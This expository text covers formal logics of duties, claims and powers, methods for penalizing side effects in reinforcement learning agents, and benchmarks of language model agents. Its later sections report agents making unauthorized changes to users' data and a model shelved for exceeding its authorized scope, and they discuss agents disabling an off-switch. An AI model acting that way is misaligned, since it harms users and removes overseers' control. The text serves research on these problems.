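Much formal work on normative relations uses the analysis of the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1913 distinguished several things lawyers meant by "a right". If Ben has a *duty* to Ann to repay a loan, then Ann has a *claim* against Ben that he repay it. The duty and the claim are the same relation, described from Ben's side and from Ann's. Ben has a *permission* towards Ann to do something if he has no duty to her not to do it. Hohfeld called this a "privilege". A *power* is the ability to change such relations by an act. For example, Ann has the power to release Ben from his debt, but a passer-by does not.

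Power is different from both physical ability and permission. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, give the example of closing a meeting by banging a wooden mallet on the table. Anyone who can lift the mallet can bang it, but doing so closes the meeting only if the person has the power to close it. Someone can also have a power without permission to use it. For example, a shop assistant who gives a discount the manager has forbidden may still have made a valid sale.

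A promise creates a duty and the matching claim. A payment or a waiver ends a duty. Delegation can create a power, for example when a manager authorises an assistant to sign orders.

### Counting the cases

A housing cooperative with ten members might have rules that cover the four relations above and five subject matters, such as money, tools and repairs. Ann's duty to Ben is different from Ben's duty to Ann, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of members and 90 × 4 × 5 = 1,800 possible relations. If there are 20 kinds of act, from lending to resigning, someone has to settle whether each kind changes each relation, which makes 20 × 1,800 = 36,000 cases.

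Even this figure counts each kind of act only once. If every act has a performer, a recipient and a subject matter, there are 9,000 particular acts and 16.2 million cases.

Quantified axioms reduce the number in the same way as they did for blocks. Let permission(x, y, m, s) mean that x has a permission towards y about matter m in situation s. One frame axiom then covers payments and permissions for all members and all subject matters:

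permission(x, y, m, do(pay(u, v, k), s)) ↔ permission(x, y, m, s)

At most one pair remains for each relation type and kind of act, so there are at most 4 × 20 = 80 pairs. Some of these need a more careful axiom. A payment from Ann to Ben can end Ann's duty to Ben but should leave her duty to Carol unchanged, so the frame axiom for payments and duties needs an exception for the payer's duty to the person paid.

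Claims need no separate axioms, because we can define Ann's claim against Ben as Ben's duty to Ann. This leaves 60 pairs of an act and a relation type. If each kind of act affects just one of the three remaining relation types, we need effect rules for only 20 pairs, and a persistence assumption covers the other 40. This assumption also covers members who have no part in an act, so the exceptions are no longer needed.

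### A loan, a part payment and a new creditor

To see how this works in detail, suppose that Ann lends Ben £100, Ben repays £40, and Ann then assigns the debt to Carol, so that Ben owes the rest to Carol instead. In the event calculus, let owes(y, x, ℓ, n) mean that y owes x exactly n pounds on loan ℓ. Five rules are enough:

Initiates(lend(x, y, ℓ, n), owes(y, x, ℓ, n), t)
Terminates(pay(y, x, ℓ, m), owes(y, x, ℓ, n), t) ← HoldsAt(owes(y, x, ℓ, n), t) ∧ m > 0
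Initiates(pay(y, x, ℓ, m), owes(y, x, ℓ, n − m), t) ← HoldsAt(owes(y, x, ℓ, n), t) ∧ 0 < m < n
Terminates(assign(x, z, ℓ), owes(y, x, ℓ, n), t) ← HoldsAt(owes(y, x, ℓ, n), t) ∧ z ≠ x
Initiates(assign(x, z, ℓ), owes(y, z, ℓ, n), t) ← HoldsAt(owes(y, x, ℓ, n), t) ∧ z ≠ x

Lending creates the debt. A payment ends the debt for the old amount and, if the payment is only partial, starts one for the remainder. An assignment ends the debt to the old creditor and starts one for the same amount to the new creditor. The HoldsAt conditions refer to the debt at the moment of the act, before the act changes it. Each loan needs a name, ℓ, because otherwise two loans of £100 from Ann to Ben would be a single fluent and Ben would owe only £100.

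| Time | Event | What Ben owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Ann lends Ben £100 | £100 to Ann |
| T₂ | Ben pays Ann £40 | £60 to Ann |
| T₃ | Ann assigns the loan to Carol | £60 to Carol |
| T₄ | Ben pays Carol £60 | Nothing |

Suppose that between T₂ and T₃ Ben promises Dan that he will mend Dan's bicycle. No rule connects promises with *owes*, so Ben still owes Ann £60 after the promise. His duty to Dan also remains after the assignment and the last payment, and nobody had to state either of these non-effects explicitly.

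A waiver takes one more line:

Terminates(waive(x, ℓ), owes(y, x, ℓ, n), t)

Only the current creditor can release Ben, because x has to be the person he owes. Ann loses this power at T₃ and Carol gains it, although powers don't appear in any rule.

The same rules give a doubtful answer if Ben has not heard about the assignment and pays the last £60 to Ann. Under the rules, he no longer owes Ann anything, so the payment has no effect and he still owes Carol £60. In many legal systems, a debtor who pays the old creditor before receiving notice of the assignment does not have to pay again. To represent this, the author needs a new fluent for whether Ben has received notice and another rule for payments, but cannot tell from the five existing rules that these are missing.

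The rules also go wrong if Ben pays part of the debt at the same moment as Ann assigns it to Carol. Both rules start from the old debt of £100, so Ben ends up owing £60 to Ann and £100 to Carol.

### Obligation in the situation calculus

The event calculus treats a debt as an ordinary fluent. Logicians have also tried to represent obligation itself in the situation calculus. Demolombe and Herzig (2004), in *Obligation Change in Dependence Logic and Situation Calculus*, stated the frame problem for obligations as characterising which obligations remain unchanged after an action. They thought the general solutions then available had practical drawbacks. Their own solution covers only obligations of a simple form, and it applies Reiter's completeness assumption to norms by assuming a complete representation of the actions and circumstances that can change an obligation.

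Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, develop this approach for legal contracts. They want a program to record that someone has paid a fine without disturbing that person's other contracts. Their basic fluent is O(s′, s), which means that situation s′ is acceptable from the standpoint of the agent's obligations in s. An obligation is whatever is true in all the acceptable situations:

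Oblg(φ, s) ↔ ∀s′ [ O(s′, s) → φ(s′) ]

Here φ(s′) means that φ is true in s′. When an action creates an obligation to have a door locked, the door is locked in every situation that remains acceptable. The frame problem for obligations then reduces to writing one successor state axiom, for O, although that axiom is very long.

In the paper's example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to have it locked again. Locking the door meets that obligation and creates a new one, to notify a manager. The main theorem states that an obligation is created by its associated action, ends when an action leaves the obligation's content true, and persists after any action that leaves that content false. The paper includes a proof only for the part about when obligations end.

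The theorem gives the right results for the fine, but it is too strict for Ann and Ben. Under it, an obligation persists until its content is true, so a creditor cannot waive it and it cannot expire. Oblg also has no argument for the creditor, so this formalism leaves out half of Hohfeld's relation between duty and claim.

The door example also contains an error, which shows how much the results for obligations depend on the other axioms. In the printed successor state axiom for *locked*, a locked door stops being locked only when an agent presses a button. An agent that unlocks the door without pressing the button therefore becomes obliged to have it locked, although the axioms imply that it is locked already. If the agent then walks away, the axioms imply that the door is still locked, so by the theorem the obligation ends even though the agent has left the door unlocked. Adding unlocking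 as a cause in the axiom for *locked* fixes the error, and the axiom for obligations needs no change.

Some obligations and rights depend on past situations as well as the current one. For instance, a lease may let the landlord end it after the tenant's third late payment in a year. *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2025) uses a version of the situation calculus whose axioms can refer to past situations. The alternative is to record the relevant history in a fluent, such as the number of late payments so far.

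### Norms that follow from current facts

Artikis and colleagues wrote two specifications of the same negotiation and used the second approach in one of them. In the negotiation, a cartographer asks explorers to bid to map a region. The winner has to report its results, and the cartographer then has to pay.

In the event calculus version, obligations are fluents that events start and end. In one example run, an explorer bids after the deadline, when it no longer has the power to bid, so its bid has no effect. Another explorer wins the task at time 8. A timeout at time 9 gives the winner a duty to report, and another timeout at time 10 ends that duty. The winner has not reported by then, so the system records a sanction against it from time 11.

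Their other version uses C+, a language of causal laws, and recomputes the duty in every state. An explorer has a duty to report if the records show a valid award and the first timeout, but neither the later timeout nor a report. By default there is no duty. The duty needs no persistence rule because it holds exactly when its conditions do. The records do need one, because the duty would disappear if the record of the award were lost.

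Norms that an act creates must persist until something ends them, but norms derived from current facts must last only as long as those facts do. Suppose that members of the cooperative may borrow tools only if they have no debts. Ben regains this permission as soon as he pays Carol the last £60. The rules for payments don't mention tools, so the change is a ramification of the payment. If the system also carried the permission's old status forward by default, it would still forbid Ben to borrow tools after he had cleared his debts.

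The rule has to run in one direction, from debts to permissions, as with the lamp and its two switches. Suppose we instead write it as a state constraint, so that a member may borrow tools if and only if that member has no debts. If the committee then bans Ben from borrowing because he broke a drill, the constraint implies that he owes somebody money. A one-way rule would not create a debt, but it would need an exception for the ban.

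It can be hard to tell which kind of norm a rule describes. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, a child born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there at the time of birth. The child's citizenship depends on the parent's status only at that time, and it persists afterwards. A program that derived it from the parent's current status would stop classifying the child as a citizen when a settled parent emigrated.

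### When a norm should not persist

The completeness assumption is better justified for norms than for blocks. A block may change colour for a reason nobody has thought of, but a duty under auction rules can end only in a way that those rules recognise, so the complete rules provide a complete list of causes. The list is still easy to get wrong, because many of the causes are not acts by any of the parties.

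Deadlines are the simplest case. If Ben has to repay Ann by Friday, the deadline can pass without either of them acting, so a system that tracks only their acts will not register it. The system needs what Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call an exogenous event, one that the agent doesn't trigger. The timeouts in the mapping example are exogenous events produced by a global clock. Whoever writes the rules still has to decide what each event does. In the mapping example, a timeout ends the duty to report and starts a sanction. Ben's debt should remain after its deadline, with Ben now recorded as late, while an offer that is open until Friday should lapse. Artikis and colleagues note that neither of their versions can directly express permission to do something no later than a certain time.

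A duty can also lose its purpose. Suppose Ben promises to water Ann's plants while she is in Spain, and she comes home a week early. Duties persist by default, so he still has to water them. The author could add a rule that Ann's return ends the duty, or could derive the duty from her absence. But the plants might also die, or a neighbour might take them in. People can keep adding such cases, as they could with the ways a telephone call can fail, so this is the qualification problem again. A default rule that a promise binds unless its purpose has lapsed would be shorter, but the system could apply it only if someone had told it what the promise was for, which Ben and Ann never stated.

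A member's death affects up to 360 of the cooperative's 1,800 relations, since the member could be on either side of a relation with each of nine others. It would be wrong to leave all of these relations in place, as persistence would, or to end them all. If Ben dies, his estate normally still owes Carol the money, but nobody inherits his promise to sing at Dan's wedding. If Carol dies, her heirs normally inherit the claim. So the author has to divide the subject matters into those that pass to someone else and those that end with the person, and may have to add the estate as an eleventh party.

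Repeal is harder to represent because it changes the rules themselves. The Initiates and Terminates rules for the loan are true at all times, so no event can disable them. One remedy is to make "rule r is in force" a fluent and add it to the conditions of every effect that r produces. After a repeal, r then creates no new duties, but its existing duties persist. British law has a default of this sort in the Interpretation Act 1978, under which repealing an act does not affect rights and liabilities that people have already acquired under it, unless the contrary intention appears. A norm that the system derives afresh from a rule would end as soon as the rule was repealed, so here too the author has to know whether a norm is created or derived. Artikis and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that the rules do not change while the system is running.

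### Running a law as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, published in 1986 by Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and colleagues, is the best-known early attempt to turn a whole statute into a program. They wrote provisions of the act as rules in the style of Prolog, so that a user could enter facts about a person and ask whether that person was a citizen. The act contains a default rule that treats an abandoned newborn found in the United Kingdom as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown".

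A more recent system is eFLINT, a programming language for norms, based on Hohfeld's relations. In *eFLINT*, van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested it on two articles of the European Union's data protection regulation, one on consent to the use of personal data and one on having errors corrected. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) reviews 11 software systems that use the language. One is an operational service, and the rest are tests and experiments.

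Every duty in eFLINT has a holder and a claimant, and every act has clauses for what it creates and what it terminates. Everything else stays as it was, except facts that the program rederives in each state. If one act would both create and terminate the same fact, creation takes precedence. The running example is an auction in which raising a hand counts as placing a bid. The minimum price of a watch is 100, and each bid after the first adds 20. After five bids, the auctioneer ends the bidding, which gives the last bidder, Bob, a duty to pay 100 + 4 × 20 = 180. (The paper's prose gives 140, which would be right for steps of 10.) The example has no act of paying, so unless someone adds one, Bob's duty will persist even after he pays.

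In eFLINT, an act by someone without the required power raises a violation but still has its effects, unlike the explorer's late bid in the mapping example, which had none. If Bob ended the bidding himself, the program would report a violation and also create the duty to pay. An author who wants such an act to have no effect has to put a condition on what it creates. The designers wanted violations to be possible in general, because a system that blocks them cannot represent a breach and respond to it with a penalty or compensation.

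A program can also check whether a set of rules has some general property. Artikis and colleagues used a solver to look for a state in which an explorer has a duty to report on a task that nobody has awarded to it. With three explorers and two rounds of bidding, no run can last more than 22 steps, and the solver found no such state within that limit. In *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios*, Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025) use the solver clingo to check such properties of eFLINT programs and to assess single cases.

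These checks are valuable because people who write contracts do make such mistakes. But the checks show only that the bookkeeping is correct for the rules as written, not that the rules match the law, let alone capture what matters morally. Van Binsbergen and colleagues name two tasks that remain with people: interpretation, which turns a legal text into rules, and qualification, which decides which of the law's terms apply to the facts of a case. They write that both are subjective and that parties may dispute them in court.

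In their auction example, Bob violates his duty to pay if the fluent undue-payment-delay is true, but no rule determines how late a payment has to be before the delay is undue. Someone has to decide that and enter it. If Bob pays after eight days, the program will work out the consequences equally well whether that person calls the delay undue or not.

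## Telling an agent what it should leave unchanged

Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room states only the task and assumes the robot will leave nearly everything else unchanged. If the robot works by maximizing a formula, this assumption has no effect unless someone includes it in the formula.

### A vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot learns by *reinforcement learning*, which means it tries actions and gradually settles on those that earn the most *reward*, a number that the designer's formula assigns to what happens. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase.

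Suppose an agent gets 50 points for delivering a box and loses one for every step. The straight path takes 8 steps but breaks a vase, and the path around the vase takes 10, so the agent earns 42 points if it breaks the vase and 40 if it doesn't. Leaving the vase out of the formula has the same effect as giving it a value of zero, so an agent that maximizes points will break it to save two steps. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the other aspects.

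The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses only side effects that would remain even if the program found the best possible behaviour for its reward, which rules out clumsiness as the cause. Better learning can even make side effects worse, since a robot that has not yet discovered the short cut leaves the vase alone.

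### What will change and what may change

Amodei and colleagues remark in a footnote that this problem "seems related to the frame problem", but don't explain how. Lindner and colleagues go a little further by splitting the reward into one part for the task and another for the rest of the environment, which has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change.

Telling an agent what to leave unchanged resembles the frame problem in the number of statements it requires. A task specifies a few changes and doesn't mention thousands of other things. Writing a separate penalty for each action and each fluent it should not disturb would take about as many formulas as writing frame axioms. In both cases, people would like a default to cover whatever they don't mention.

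But a fluent missing from an action's lists in STRIPS keeps its value, while a fluent missing from a reward function can take any value without affecting the reward. The persistence assumption works in STRIPS because most of the world stays as it is when a robot moves a box. The vase has no similar protection, because the robot searches for the actions that score highest, and some of those break vases.

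A robot could therefore completely solve the frame problem and still break the vase. It could prove that the vase will break on the straight path and survive on the other, and then take the straight path for the two extra points. Solving the frame problem lets the robot predict what will change, but it must also know which changes are allowed, which is the side-effect problem.

A missing frame axiom is also easier to notice than a missing penalty. Without the axiom, a proof fails, as in the telephone example, and the designer at least knows that something is wrong. A robot that lacks a penalty for breaking the vase still delivers the box quickly. It could use the broken pieces to correct a false prediction about the vase, but it couldn't learn from them that it should have gone round.

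### Why a list of forbidden changes has no end

A penalty for breaking the vase doesn't cover the other damage the robot could do. Amodei and colleagues give the examples of shorting out electrical sockets and damaging walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, describes writing out all such constraints as labour-intensive and brittle. The list is open-ended, like the list of preconditions in the qualification problem. Anyone can add another item, such as waking the baby or letting the cat out, and the designer may have no fluent for it. The prohibitions also have exceptions, since a robot that must never break a window should perhaps break one during a fire.

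A designer can instead list the changes the robot is allowed to make. In a method by Shun Zhang and colleagues, the agent may change certain features of its environment freely and asks its supervisor about others. This is safer because if the designer forgets a feature, the robot asks an unnecessary question instead of breaking something. But moving a box also stirs up dust, wears the carpet and drains the battery. Unless someone has chosen the features sensibly, the robot will ask about all of these and be as useless as the robot that kept working through irrelevant implications in order to ignore them while the bomb ticked.

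### A penalty for departing from a baseline

A more general approach is to penalize change itself. The agent's total reward becomes

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for doing action a in state s, and s′ is the resulting state. The function d measures how far s′ deviates from a *baseline* state b, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Lindner and colleagues show that most proposals have this form.

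In the example, any penalty above two points makes the robot walk round the vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out omelettes, but a penalty allows them if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

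The formula therefore separates intended effects from unintended ones only by the size of the reward. If breaking the vase loses the robot ten points, it will take two extra steps to avoid the vase, but not twelve. Some flexibility of this kind is necessary, because an agent cannot avoid every side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a car that has to drive through puddles because every road to its destination has them.

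The approach assumes that change is usually for the worse. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) attributes this to people having already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The paper also uses the arrangement as evidence of what people care about. If Alice has been walking about a room for some time and a fragile vase in the middle is still whole, she has probably been taking care to avoid it. The paper's algorithm simulates what people might have done to infer what they care about, and steers the robot round the vase without anyone having written a penalty for breaking it.

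### Three baselines and how they fail

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. A robot with this baseline has a reason to prevent all change, including change that has nothing to do with it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference* and illustrate it with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi, so the robot takes the dish off the belt on the way to its goal.

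The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the robot had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is on the belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the robot gets a reward for taking it off. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be in pieces, so an intact vase now counts as a deviation. Suppose the robot loses one point for each step this deviation lasts. With ten steps left, it would lose ten points by keeping the vase safe. It scores higher if it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is known as *offsetting*.

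The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the robot has done so far. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the penalty stops and the robot has no reason to put the vase back. But this baseline misses delayed effects. When the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one after the action and one after inaction, with the robot doing nothing further in either.

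That remedy also has problems. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives an example, which Lindner and colleagues discuss, of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. In the simulated future, the robot does nothing after opening the door, so it is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. It then gets no credit for closing the door behind it, although people would want it to offset the effect of opening the door in this way.

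Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If a robot driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty measured against doing nothing would not penalize the robot for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. The designer could use "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but that works only for driving, and the aim was a penalty that works for any task.

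Every baseline except the starting state also requires predicting what would happen if the robot did nothing. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues got these predictions from a perfect model of the environment. A robot in a house would have to work out for itself which things stay the same and which change on their own, so a penalty of this kind depends on a solution to the frame problem rather than replacing one.

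### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The other choice is how to measure deviation from the baseline. One option is the difficulty of returning to it, but a single irreversible action makes return impossible and raises the penalty to its maximum. A robot that has broken one vase can then break ninety-nine more without further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which considers every state instead of just the baseline. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from s to x. (Another version gives less credit to states that take longer to reach.) If S is the set of all states, the deviation is

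d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The measure is the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with the baseline, with any gain counted as zero.

Suppose a room has four vases and a state records only which vases are whole. There are 2⁴ = 16 states, and a robot can reach all of them while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase leaves 8 reachable states, so the deviation is 8/16 = 0.5. Breaking a second leaves 4 and raises the deviation to 0.75, so the second vase adds only half as much as the first. In a room with more vases, the tenth would add about a thousandth. Few people would value vases this way, but nobody chose these numbers, which follow from counting states.

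The experiments used grids of a few squares, in which the agent learned over 10,000 episodes. Besides the sushi and the vase on the belt, there was a box that blocked the way to the goal. Pushing it down into a corner gave the shortest path but left it stuck, while pushing it to the right took slightly longer and left it movable. Krakovna and colleagues scaled performance so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the undesired one:

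| Environment | No penalty | Relative reachability with an unsuitable baseline | Relative reachability with stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 (starting state) | Near 1 |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | 0 (inaction, discounted version) | Near 1 |
| Box | 0 | Not applicable | Near 1 |

In two of the three environments, the agent did fairly well without any penalty, and a badly designed penalty made it behave as badly as possible. Only the box environment shows that the penalty prevents damage that would otherwise occur.

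The choice of β also qualifies these results. For each penalty and environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a function representing the designer's true preferences, which the agent cannot see. So the experiments show that a suitable β exists, but the researchers found it by using prior knowledge of what good behaviour was.

### Keeping other goals attainable

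Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with attainable goals. Besides the task reward R, the agent has a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward it could get under Rᵢ if it did a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they define

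Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |
Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

An action is penalized if it changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase. λ plays the role of β, and Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as how wrong the designer suspects R to be.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue other goals as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. An agent that has been switched off can pursue no goals, so disabling its off-switch greatly increases what it can attain, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. But penalizing gains can also get in the way of improvements, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

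Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids, with 30 auxiliary rewards generated at random for each trial. In most of the grids, the agent had to reach a goal without causing a particular side effect. The table compares the full method, several altered versions, relative reachability and ordinary learning without a penalty. "Yes" means the best possible outcome.

| Method | Crate not stuck in corner | Person not hit | Off-switch left working | Rescued vase kept safe | Moving pallet left alone |
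|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and penalized absolute differences, so the table provides little evidence about whether goals are a better measure than states.

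Their most striking result is that as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. They conclude that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so preserving its ability to achieve arbitrary goals also preserves its ability to achieve the one the designer should have specified.

The penalty's weight, λ, still matters. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can attain no auxiliary reward. The penalty then equals the scale, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective. Lindner and colleagues object that the range of useful values may be so narrow that a single reduction in λ takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

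### Later versions

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* turns the penalty into a reward for staying able to do possible future tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to attainable utility, but allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ while the system runs. The method has statistical guarantees about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, which removes much of the guesswork about λ, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

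Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues studied side effects in automated planning in *Planning to avoid side effects* (2022). A STRIPS-style planner suits this problem because each action already has lists of what it changes. The simplest method would be to give a penalty of one point for each step and, say, five for each fluent outside the goal that ends up with a new value. The straight path then has a penalty of 8 + 5 = 13, and the path round the vase has a penalty of 10. But the robot has also changed its own position, so the designer has to decide whether that counts.

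In 2023 Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith wrote about *epistemic* side effects, which are effects on what people know or believe. Suppose a robot moves a spare key from one drawer to another equally good one. Nothing is broken and the robot can easily put the key back, but the key's owner, who assumes that things stay where they were, now has a false belief about where it is.

### Whether a general penalty avoids listing values

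Turner and colleagues claim that their agents avoid side effects "without specification of what counts as a side effect". This is true in the sense that none of the random rewards was written to protect the crate or the person. But someone had already chosen what the grids contained, and when a state consists of little more than the positions of an agent and a crate, even a random reward depends partly on where the crate is.

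Suppose an agent's state representation of a house records whether a vase is whole and whether there is a smudge on the wall, and that nobody can restore the exact smudge after it is wiped off. Under the simplest form of relative reachability, wiping the wall and breaking the vase each halve the number of reachable states, so they get the same penalty. The designer can leave smudges out of the state or give them less weight, but either choice is a judgement that smudges matter less than vases. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about a spinning fan, which can count as constant or constantly changing, depending on how the state is described.

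Lindner and colleagues give a more serious example. A program runs a chemical plant and has to maximize production, with a penalty on the mass of waste it produces relative to an idle plant. Some reactions produce harmless waste such as oxygen, and others produce poison. The penalty favours a reaction with little waste, even if most of that waste is toxic. Adjusting the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because any weight low enough to keep the plant running also allows the poison. The same kind of penalty would also discourage the program from using a free way to capture carbon dioxide if it found one.

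The remedies reintroduce value judgments. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about reaching them, and learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest auxiliary tasks, such as handling vases and cleaning, so that the agent becomes sensitive to whatever affects those tasks. Both seem sensible, but whoever picks the tasks chooses what to protect. Lindner and colleagues conclude that specifying the value of side effects is still an open problem.

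So a designer who uses a general penalty still has to state values, but can often do so much more briefly. A designer who protects the task of handling vases, for example, doesn't have to list all the ways to break a vase. The persistence assumption similarly removed the need to list every non-effect, and it too covers only the fluents that someone has chosen.

### Unrequested changes by language model agents

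Many agents now receive their tasks in ordinary language. For example, someone might ask a language model agent with access to their e-mail, calendar and files to move a meeting. The agent has learned a good deal from text about what people mind, but it may still change something nobody asked it to change, such as deleting another appointment to make room for the meeting.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make unauthorized changes, using 11 frontier models and 201 simulated office tasks that contain deliberate traps. For each task, the benchmark specifies what the user has authorized, and a deterministic program checks each run for changes outside that boundary. The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. They also did so in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which a test of the goal alone would have passed. The risk was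 highest when the request was ambiguous, but the rate still averaged 8.4 per cent in tasks where the request was clear and the trap lay in how the data or tools were connected. Because the traps are deliberate, these rates are not estimates for ordinary office work.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found much lower rates in tasks without such traps. It compares an agent that works through a computer terminal with one that uses ready-made tools. Its automatic checks covered only whether the requested result existed at the end, so an agent that also created a duplicate record would pass. The researchers therefore reviewed the agents' requests for changes afterwards, looking at tasks that asked only for information, where any change is unrequested. The terminal agent made changes in 9 of 465 such tasks (1.9 per cent) and the tool-using agent in 2 of 466 (0.4 per cent).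 With only eleven cases, the difference could be chance. The paper also warns that an unwanted change, which affects a single record in its tests, could set off other changes in a system with automatic business rules.

Two other benchmarks, AppWorld and AutomationBench, do check that nothing else has changed. This is fairly easy in software, because a program can compare all the records before and after a run and flag any difference not on a short list of permitted changes. This check turns the STRIPS assumption into a test, and it works because a database has a definite list of records.

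An agent that did nothing would pass every check for unrequested changes, just as an agent with too large a λ never reaches its goal. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. At the time, the company's head of safety systems described a similar trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

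## Whether moral relevance can be written as rules

A check for unauthorized changes assumes that the user's authorization is valid. But if someone got it by lying, most people would say it doesn't count. Many other things can also rob a permission or promise of its moral force, and listing them all seems as hopeless as listing the ways a telephone call can fail. Some philosophers conclude that no set of rules can capture morality, and two of them have argued for this from the frame problem.

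### From the frame problem to morality

Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, use the term "frame problem" for what is here called the relevance problem. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as computation, in which the mind manipulates representations by rules that someone could write as a computer program.
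2. This approach has long faced the relevance problem and has not overcome it.
3. So people probably don't pick out relevant facts by following such rules.
4. Moral judgement also depends on picking out relevant facts.
5. So people can master morality even if no exceptionless general principles fully systematize it, and probably none do.

An exceptionless principle is a rule that is true in every case, as "lying is always wrong" would be if it were correct. Horgan and Timmons write, cautiously, that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for the claim that such principles cannot fully capture morality.

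How people make moral judgements is also in dispute. Horgan and Timmons, in *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, contrast two models. On the rationalist model, people generally reason from moral principles. On the intuitionist model, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has defended, they generally rely on gut feeling. The relevance problem makes the rationalist model harder to defend if people must use the principles to find the relevant facts as well as to weigh them.

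Judging from language models, the relevance problem may arise for explicit rules but not for computation in general. Horgan and Timmons could accept this and keep part of their conclusion, because a network that judged moral cases well without stated principles would have mastered moral judgment without them.

The inference from how skilled people judge to what morality itself is like is weaker. A strong chess player finds good moves without an exact rule for the best one, but such a rule exists: a move is best if no other move guarantees a better result against perfect play. Nobody can apply this rule in most positions, yet it determines which moves are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) draws a similar distinction for morality. A *standard* explains why acts are right or wrong, while a *guide* helps people decide what to do.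 "Buy low and sell high" is a standard for success on the stock market, but it is useless as a guide. The frame problem concerns how people decide, so it is evidence about guides more than about standards.

The argument does remove one reason for believing in moral principles. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, describes how Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith infer from people's competence with moral concepts that rules govern those concepts. If people can be competent without such rules, their competence is no longer evidence that the rules exist.

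### A promise that changes sides

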